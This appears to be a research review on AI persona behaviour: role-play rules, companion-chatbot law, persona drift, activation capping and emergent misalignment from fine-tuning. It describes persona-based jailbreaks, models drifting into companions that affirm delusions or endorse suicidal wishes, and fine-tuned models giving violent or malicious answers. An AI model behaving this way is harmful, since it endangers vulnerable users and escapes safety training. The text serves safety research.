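OpenAI ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody outside the company can override a root-level rule. Users can explicitly override a user-level rule, and context alone can override a guideline. For example, a request to speak like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

In the 2025 edition, the rule against lying was at the user level, so a user who set up a game could have the model claim a different identity. That gave users more control than Anthropic's rule about admitting to being an AI, which a business can't switch off.

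A rule called "Respect real-world ties", which was at the root level, forbids any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human relationships. In one example, a user confesses romantic feelings. OpenAI accepts a warm reply but rejects one in which the model returns the feelings and claims to see the user as nobody else could. The rule would probably allow a jealous lover in a single scene, but it would forbid one who told a lonely user every night to stop seeing friends, however the user had set up the role.

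In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenage users that put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, and rule out immersive romantic role-play. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it aims to benefit users, not to pursue revenue or the kind of unhelpful time on the site that the manipulative farewells produce.

OpenAI announced the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should understand what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they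 want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two editions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of rules essentially unchanged. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Role-play with a distressed user is a difficult case because the user has asked for two incompatible things.

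### A cynical detective and a user in distress

Suppose an adult user asks an assistant to play Vic, a burnt-out detective who thinks everyone lets you down in the end, and adds that Vic must never break character. They trade gloomy jokes for half an hour. Then the user writes that they lost their job today, their friends have stopped calling, and that nobody would notice if they were gone.

The most faithful reply is for Vic to agree, perhaps by saying that nobody ever notices and pouring another drink. That reply would score well on a role-playing test, but it could be disastrous.

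Claude's reason to stop playing Vic would be concern for the user, not honesty, since Vic's cynicism isn't a lie under Anthropic's rules. The job and the friends sound like real life, and the last remark may be a sign of suicidal thoughts. An actor who noticed this in a scene partner would pause the scene. Claude could begin in a softened version of Vic's voice, but it should find out whether the user is in danger and, if so, give details of emergency help. If the user then asked whether anyone was really there, the question would probably be sincere, and Claude would have to say that it is an AI.

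OpenAI's rules lead to a similar reply, but less directly. In the 2025 edition, the section on supporting users in mental health discussions had only user-level authority, so an instruction to "never break character" could be read as overriding it. But the current edition tells the model to consider what the user intended, and someone who sets up a detective game has probably not decided how they want to be treated in a crisis. OpenAI also warns the model against the opposite mistake of treating "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. The model can avoid both mistakes by asking the user directly.

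OpenAI's examples also show how not to leave the role. When a user says they might kill themselves, the company rejects a reply that opens with "I am not a therapist" and gives a phone number. It also rejects changing the subject or cheerfully telling the user how much there is to live for. The approved reply acknowledges the pain, then suggests talking to someone the user trusts and gives crisis lines. The rule against undermining real-world ties would stop Vic from saying that the user's friends are worthless but he will always be there, which may be the most tempting line for the makers of a companion product.

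If the user answers that the message was part of the story, both sets of rules allow Vic to return. The question would have interrupted the game for only a few seconds, so a model can reasonably ask it even when most such messages turn out to be part of the story. Neither company's rules guarantee that a model will notice the change, especially if the user has been writing bleak fiction for weeks.

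### The law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and it exempts customer service bots and some characters in video games. Its main duties fall on the company that runs the chatbot:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must clearly disclose that it is an AI.
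- The company must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts.
- Users it knows to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them.

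People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law on AI companions took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It also requires a procedure for suicidal users and a reminder every three hours, for adults as well as minors.

If a user clearly told Vic they were having suicidal thoughts, the duty to refer them to a crisis service would apply. The app could do this with a notice beside the chat while Vic kept talking, so the law doesn't necessarily require a character to leave its role. Using a notice might spare the user an abrupt rejection, but it would do little good if Vic kept agreeing that nobody cared.

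The laws deal much less directly with jealousy, dependence and delusion. A character could spend an evening persuading an adult to give up their friends without mentioning self-harm, and neither the disclosure nor the crisis procedure would address this. Similarly, a teenager who chats for two hours every night might never see a reminder. From July 2027 California will also require companies to report their number of crisis referrals each year, which should give researchers a first count of how often crisis conversations happen.

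## Drift away from the assistant persona during a conversation

A chatbot can start to behave like a companion character without being asked to. In one test conversation, a simulated user told a Qwen assistant about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. The assistant had no persona prompt, but it eventually promised to stay with the user forever and missed a possible reference to suicide. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call this persona drift, which means that a model slips out of its usual assistant persona and behaves uncharacteristically.

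Persona drift is leakage within a single conversation. The model's parameters don't change, so a new chat starts with the usual assistant again.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for drift. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It compares the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. In one example, a Claude base model continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model had David write a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of what David wants.

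In the formula from Kang and colleagues, p(z | c) is the probability of each kind of speaker given the context. Post-training makes it strongly favour the Assistant, but the context grows with every message and can start to favour another speaker. As an invented example, suppose the Assistant is at first 99 times as likely as a devoted companion, and each exchange is twice as likely in a companion's conversation as in an assistant's. After seven exchanges, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of the companion. A conversation could reverse a strong default this way without any single message looking like an attack.

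Marks and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence. One is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples seems to teach the model what sort of character the Assistant is. Another is that models reproduce ideas from fiction. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, which is common for rogue AIs in AI takeover stories. Post-training seems unlikely to have taught it that.

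Other evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Models mostly represent the Assistant with the same internal features that they use for people and characters in their training text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotions from base models' activations as accurately as from assistants' activations. These findings show that post-training reuses much of what pretraining built, though it may also add something of its own.

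### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In what they call the operating system view, the model only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. In the opposite view, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. This view is named after the shoggoth, a tentacled monster that internet memes show wearing a friendly mask.

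Other positions fall in between. Suppose a company trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies, or it might learn a simple mechanism that switches to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. That character would be honest, but the system as a whole would still deceive the user.

One experiment shows that post-training can affect what a model writes for the user as well as for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide the model's next task. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about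 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's message, and the same thing could happen when an assistant is used to simulate a customer or voter.

The result could mean that the model has goals of its own, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes, so it doesn't decide between the views. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports another difference: post-trained models can recognise when they are generating text, but base models can't. The paper interprets this to mean that any "self" the model has is the Assistant character, which also fits more than one view.

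*Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that giving the Assistant good values might be most of what is needed for safety if the operating system view is right, but could leave a hidden agent unchanged if the shoggoth view is right. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could make the persona selection model less accurate, though they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

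### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, with 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts for every role, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
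2. A second model judged whether each reply really expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
3. For each role, they averaged the activations in the model's middle layer over every word of the remaining replies. The result is a role vector, a long list of numbers that represents how the model's activations look when it plays that role.
4. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the role vectors differed most.
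5. They averaged the activations from the model's ordinary replies in the same way, to see where the Assistant lay among the roles.

The leading direction was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the extreme of the evaluator end, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. The leading direction therefore seems to measure how much a persona resembles the Assistant.

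To measure this more directly, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis as

v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation when fully playing a role

A reply's position on the axis is its projection ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's activation. A high value means the model is in a state typical of the Assistant. The measure leaves out a lot, since the directions that distinguish the roles accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chats.

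Gemma's base model had almost the same leading direction. This is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers ran the base model on replies written by the assistant version. The similarity shows that the base model can distinguish Assistant-like text from a ghost's monologue, which a model of human text should do anyway.

The researchers also pushed the activations of two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". This made the models more likely to describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to describe a religious purpose. The Assistant thus seems to draw on helpful human characters from the training text and to acquire its identity as an AI later.

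### Steering along the axis

Steering means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. Lu and colleagues steered the three assistants away from the Assistant end while the models played roles close to that end, such as economist or debugger. Without steering, a Qwen model told to be an economist still said it was a language model made by Alibaba, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

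Steering towards the Assistant had the opposite effect. The researchers tested it with 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that told the model to play someone who would go along with a harmful request. Without steering, the model gave harmful replies 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when it received the same requests without a role. Steering significantly reduced the harmful replies, usually without an outright refusal. For example, when told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, the steered Llama suggested a boycott instead of vandalism.

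### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift without jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The assistants stayed close to their usual position when they helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The researchers also grouped individual messages by the position of the reply that followed.

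| Messages that kept the assistant persona | Messages that caused drift |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demanding that it describe its experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Asking for writing in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Revealing emotional vulnerability |

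Emotional conversations are common. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a UK survey of 2,028 people in which 33% reported using AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation.

Where a reply falls on the axis seems to depend most on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Drift could still build up gradually, as in the worked example, because a message late in an emotional conversation also reflects everything that came before it. But the result suggests that a change of subject can bring the Assistant back. In one test, Qwen was playing an insider trader and answering unethical questions. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions,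 Qwen returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

The speed of drift also depends on the model. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) studied two small assistants, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and found internal features that are active when a model speaks as a character and mostly inactive when it speaks as the Assistant. In Gemma, one of these features was active in 4.3% of ordinary Assistant conversations, compared with 23% of conversations where the user expressed stress and 16% where the user was angry. Gemma switched into this in-character state at once, sometimes adding stage directions to its replies, while Llama moved into it over several turns.

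Coding may not protect the assistant persona as well as the first study suggests. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused a real coding session of thousands of steps at various points and asked 23 models an unrelated question, such as which programming language they liked best. A model that normally says it has no preferences might choose Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after meaningless filler text of the same length.

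The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model worked on short coding tasks, and Ding and colleagues measured wording after a long session, when the subject had changed. Liking Python is also harmless. The shift often appeared by the first measurement and didn't build up steadily, and an unrelated coding session had a similar effect. Models may simply pick up a more informal manner from any real working conversation.

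Researchers also use "persona drift" for the opposite change, when a model gradually stops playing an assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One possible cause is that the model attends less to the opening prompt as the conversation grows. A simulated voter might therefore revert to being an assistant, much as an assistant can lose its own persona while talking to a distressed user. In both cases the recent conversation outweighs the prompt or post-training that set the persona.

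### Does drift cause the harm?

Lu and colleagues tested the link with harmful behaviour by giving each model a role and an innocent question, then a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model went along with the request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation. The character also matters, since a demon gave more harmful replies than an angel even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. Moving away from the Assistant therefore makes harm possible but not inevitable. Replies close to the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

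In that experiment, the researchers assigned the roles. The evidence that natural drift leads to harm comes from a few case studies. In one, Qwen at first answered cautiously when a user suggested that it was conscious. As the user kept pushing, it moved away from the Assistant end and eventually called the user, whose family was worried, a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In another, Llama began to present itself as a user's special companion and then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

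These conversations show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Language models played the users in most of the study's conversations, and simulated users differ from real ones in many ways. The three assistants are also far behind today's best models, and none used step-by-step reasoning in these tests.

An assistant might also fail a distressed user without drifting, by not connecting warning signs scattered across a conversation. For example, a student might mention poor sleep, a lost appetite and missed classes at different points while asking for help with coursework. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* had mental health support workers set standards for nine scenarios. The two Claude models it tested met these standards in 68 to 97% of conversations when the user revealed the warning signs together, but in 59 to 87% when the signs were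 scattered. Keeping a model closer to the Assistant persona wouldn't necessarily help it connect such signs.

### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant can make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed a method that steps in only when a reply falls below a threshold on the axis. They call it activation capping, although it actually sets a minimum. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

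h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3v, which raises the projection to 10 without changing the rest of the activation.

The researchers applied capping to every word, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, from the middle of the network onwards. To choose the threshold τ, they compared several percentiles of the projections from their role-play data. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability and was close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. If the threshold is near that average, capping must also adjust many ordinary replies, though often only slightly, whereas Anthropic describes it as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone.

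Capping cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may be a little optimistic. Many jailbreaks still worked. If 80% succeeded at first, for example, a 60% cut would leave 32%.

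The researchers also replayed the user messages from the case studies with capping switched on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. Since the researchers changed only the activations, this is good evidence that a model's position on the axis affects how it treats a vulnerable user, at least in these conversations.

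### What capping does to role-play the user wants

None of the tests measured whether a capped model can still play a character well. The paper's only direct evidence is an example in which Qwen was asked to play an insider trader. With capping, Qwen still took on the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is the desired response to a jailbreak, but it would make the model less useful for writing a crime novel.

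There are reasons to expect capping to do some damage. The threshold is roughly at the average Assistant reply, and the axis is defined so that the average role-playing reply lies below that. Capping will therefore usually act on role-play, including harmless role-play. Requests for a particular writer's voice also moved models away from the Assistant, so capping might make fiction blander too.

Danilov and colleagues come closest to testing this. When they suppressed two of the features linked to immersion, the characters became much simpler, and the model often introduced them in the Assistant's voice before playing them. But they suppressed these features strongly and in small models, and capping is a different and probably gentler intervention.

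They also found that role-playing models keep much of the Assistant even without capping. They had Gemma play a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of each character's replies, and of the Assistant's, but it was almost absent when Gemma wrote a story about a character. This could help explain why models play villains too nicely, and a novelist might get a nastier villain by asking for a story instead of a conversation. The study didn't include villains, so this is only a guess.

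Simulations of users could also get worse. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations linked to playing the user. Across 3,150 simulated conversations, the further the model was along this direction, the more its messages resembled those of real users, with a correlation of 0.43. This suggests that a simulator needs to leave the assistant's usual state to sound human, although the direction isn't the Assistant Axis.

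Later work doesn't seem to have measured how capping affects role-play that users want. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) trained models to make the same safety decisions whatever persona they were playing, then tested them on CharacterEval, a role-playing benchmark. The trained models resisted persona-based jailbreaks much better and played harmless characters about as well as before. Researchers could run the same test on capped models, or use Yi and colleagues' 800 characters to check whether capping worsens the portrayal of villains more than that of heroes.

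A developer could also switch capping off whenever a user asks for a character, but it would then be off in some cases where it is needed. The jailbreaks that capping is meant to stop begin with the same request, and a user who asked for a gloomy detective may become distressed partway through the role-play.

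## Fine-tuning that changes the assistant's character

Starting a new chat restores an assistant that has drifted out of its usual persona. Fine-tuning has a more lasting effect because it changes the model's parameters, which affect every later conversation. For example, the assistant that Zhao and colleagues trained to play Freddy Krueger stopped refusing most dangerous requests.

Fine-tuning can change an assistant's character even when the training data contain no villain. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. The effect is a worry for anyone who trains a model to simulate people, because data that faithfully represent people are full of false beliefs, prejudice and careless mistakes.

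### Insecure code and its controls

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python, each followed by code with a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for a flaw and the assistant didn't mention it. The researchers then asked the trained model unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how often the problem occurs.

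Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets used in the original study.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a program | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

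The secure control shows that training on code doesn't cause the problem by itself. The educational control is more surprising, because the assistant's answers were identical to those in the insecure dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request changes what the answer implies about the assistant. Someone who hides a flaw in a stranger's program probably means harm, whereas someone who writes a flawed example for a teacher doesn't. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the educational models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure dataset, so they had learned from their training.

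### What the controls mean for training on human faults

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on answers to the antibiotics question from the 2013 Eurobarometer. If each prompt contains only the question, every "yes" is an example of the assistant giving false medical information. If the prompt describes a respondent and asks what that person answered, the same "yes" is an accurate report. The educational control suggests the second format is much safer, but nobody has run this comparison on survey data.

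The developer would also need an equivalent of the secure control, such as a copy of the assistant trained on correct answers in the same format. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, so without this copy the developer might blame the respondents' mistakes for damage that any training would have done. For the same reason, Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned only if it behaves worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

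A prompt that explains the bad answers doesn't fully prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the wrapper stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%. A survey simulator might similarly pass ordinary safety tests but give misaligned answers when a prompt looks like a questionnaire.

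Adding good examples can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python template. Human data also mix good and bad examples, since most people are right about most things. The developer of a simulator should therefore run the safety tests with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

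### Which models are vulnerable

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o, which again became misaligned, and with 12 open-weight models. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In one test, one of these two, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After fine-tuning on secure code, it wrote "end the friendship", but after fine-tuning on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun.

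Three more models became misaligned in one of two runs, and two of these were base models, so assistant training isn't necessary for the effect. Safety training doesn't seem necessary either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but hadn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Training it on bad advice misaligned it about as much as it did the normal version.

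Wang and colleagues also examined what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that researchers can try to interpret. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned copies behave better. These results fit the persona selection model.

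If the implied character matters most, openly malicious answers should do more damage than mistaken ones. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning two small assistants on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Answers written in the style of an evil character made both assistants strongly misaligned, while incorrect advice had almost no effect. But incorrect advice did misalign GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' study, so the result for incorrect advice may not extend to larger models.

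### Training against what a model believes

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, investigated whether something like the difference between an honest mistake and a lie matters in training. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, then repeatedly rewrite them to make them worse. Another model sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. In one example, the mildest answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

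The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter assistant, on each level. In maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after the mildest errors to more than 60% after the worst. The other three subjects showed the same trend. In all four, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. Its general knowledge suffered little. The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely but still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice questions.

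Wilder answers differ from mild ones in more than believability, so the researchers also ran a more controlled experiment with 12 facts from Wikipedia's page on current events. For each fact they made a pair of datasets that were the same except that one stated the true outcome and the other a false one. After training, they estimated how far the model still believed the truth. They used a probe, a simple formula that reads from the model's activations how true it considers a statement, and calculated

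surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. If the true statements averaged 3, the false ones averaged 1, and s was 2, the surviving belief would be 1. A value of zero or below means the false fact has displaced the true one.

Every trained model stated the false fact when asked, but the models that still believed the truth were more misaligned. Across the facts, remaining belief in the truth correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and at 0.77 on a second set. The exception was a false fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than the model's remaining belief in the truth predicted.

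The researchers then taught the same false facts in another way. To make the first datasets, they had instructed a model to assert the false outcome, then removed that instruction before training. The new datasets described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They instilled the false facts more deeply and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

That is fairly good evidence that the way a model learns a falsehood matters as well as its content. It doesn't prove that disbelief is the whole cause, because the stories also differed in wording, and the models trained on them showed a slower rise in misalignment as surviving belief increased. However, Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because obviously wrong advice led to more absurd answers, which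 they counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Ordinary content filters wouldn't have caught the problem. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, because a wrong fact about current events isn't harmful to read.

### Do human mistakes carry the same risk?

A student who writes 2(x + 3) = 2x + 3 probably believes it, but a model trained to write this line as its own answer can usually expand the expression correctly. Training on honest human mistakes could therefore resemble training the model to lie. But most students' mistakes are mild, closer to the single wrong step that led to little misalignment in Qwen3.6 than to the nonsense that led to a lot. The text may also show that its author was confused, not malicious.

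In the closest test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human errors, including about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions and 6,000 functions with security flaws from public code. Some of the trained models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent. Once the researchers excluded models that produced too much nonsense, the misalignment rate was below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was barely active, and correct human data had nearly the same effect as incorrect data. The problem seemed to come mostly from training on unfamiliar human writing. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the examples first, the trained models were more coherent and less misaligned, though rewriting would defeat the purpose of training a simulator to sound human.

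These results are reassuring but don't settle the matter. The incoherence appeared after only 5 to 10 training steps, so the models that passed the filter may not have learned much from the errors. Wang and colleagues don't rule out true emergent misalignment from human data. Their version of GPT-4o without safety training also did worse, giving misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning and up to three times as often afterwards, mainly on the kinds of questions where it had already behaved badly. Benign human data caused this increase too, so the human errors were not the main reason for it.

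Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a clearer effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They collected chemistry questions from online and fine-tuned Qwen models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted set caused more. Since even the upvoted answers caused some misalignment, part of the effect must come from something other than mistakes. Readers may also have downvoted some answers for being rude or dangerous, so the difference between the sets may not be due only to mistakes.

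Training on mistakes can also make a model less useful without making it malicious. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught three small assistants a single algebra misconception, such as the one about brackets. The models started applying it to problems that a real student with that misconception would have got right. This is leakage on a small scale, and correct examples reduced it. In some cases, making a quarter of the training data correct was enough to limit the misconception to the problems it should affect. Models that learned ten misconceptions at once didn't have this problem. The study used only artificially generated algebra and measured accuracy, so it can't show whether a model that learns to be a bad student also becomes less safe.

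### Survey answers

Researchers already fine-tune models on people's answers and choices. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) used 929 Americans' decisions about whether to attack one of two targets to test whether such training makes simulated people more varied and realistic. But no published experiment seems to have trained a model on real survey answers or behavioural data and then tested it for emergent misalignment. The risk to survey simulators is therefore inferred from studies of fine-tuning on code, advice and false facts.

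The closest studies, which use personality traits, suggest that training on this kind of material can be compatible with safety. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), adversarial training on statements from a personality questionnaire made a model safer. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ten sets of training text sorted by personality trait. The set expressing low agreeableness preserved a Llama model's safety best, which may be because a disagreeable character is more willing to refuse. Neither study covers the harder case of respondents whose beliefs the model would label false.

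The risk probably varies a lot between questions. Answers to a survey about favourite foods don't conflict with anything the model has learned, but endorsements of conspiracy theories would if the training presented them as the assistant's own views. Keeping the persona prompt in every training example should help, because it attributes the answer to a particular respondent, which is accurate even if the answer is false.

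### Misaligned models can be worse simulators

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found signs that a model that stops behaving like an assistant also gets worse at playing people. They fine-tuned four large assistants on the insecure and secure code from the original study. Each version then answered 30 questions about morality ten times as each of 100 different characters. For example, a model playing a tour guide who specialised in Himalayan plants had to say how strongly the guide agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority.

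On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The other three models also moved towards the extremes after fine-tuning on insecure code. In a simulated survey, this would make people with mild opinions appear to have very strong ones.

The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question. On average, it fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the answers varied roughly four times as much. For GPT-4o, a character's ten answers to a question spanned at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

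Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, a breakdown in the model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable. A general loss of ability doesn't explain it well. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a test of general knowledge, although the test had only 228 questions and could have missed a small drop. GPT-4o also made no mistakes when asked to look up numbers in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format.

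Consistency also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so answers varied about two and a half times as much as before. Most of the loss was therefore not due to bad examples, and anyone who fine-tunes a simulator on harmless data should check that its characters still give stable answers. The loss probably depends on how aggressive the training is. One Qwen model's ordinary answers became largely incoherent after training on secure code. With gentler settings, training on good medical advice reduced consistency by 26% in two Qwen models, while three harmful datasets reduced it by 38 to 47%.

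The shift to extreme answers looks more specific to bad data. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o chose the most extreme answers 30% of the time before fine-tuning, 27% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 60% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

Costa and Vicente found that the characters became cruder and less stable, but they had no human answers for comparison, so they didn't directly measure how faithfully the characters simulated people. A real tour guide might hold strong moral views, but would be unlikely to swing between strong agreement and strong disagreement when asked the same question ten times.

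The study's results also don't fully fit the idea that a misaligned assistant is simply playing a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering without a persona, instead rated nearly all moral concerns highly, including those two. Training may have both made a darker character more prominent and blurred the differences between characters.

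### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

A developer who trains a model on a character's bad medical advice would like to know how much bad advice it will give on other subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that a simple formula often answers this. They fine-tuned five assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, using many different training settings. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice on the subject of its training and on others, such as cooking or home repairs. The two rates roughly follow

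Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and p_out is the rate on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 10% becomes −1.28, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it, and α sets the starting level.

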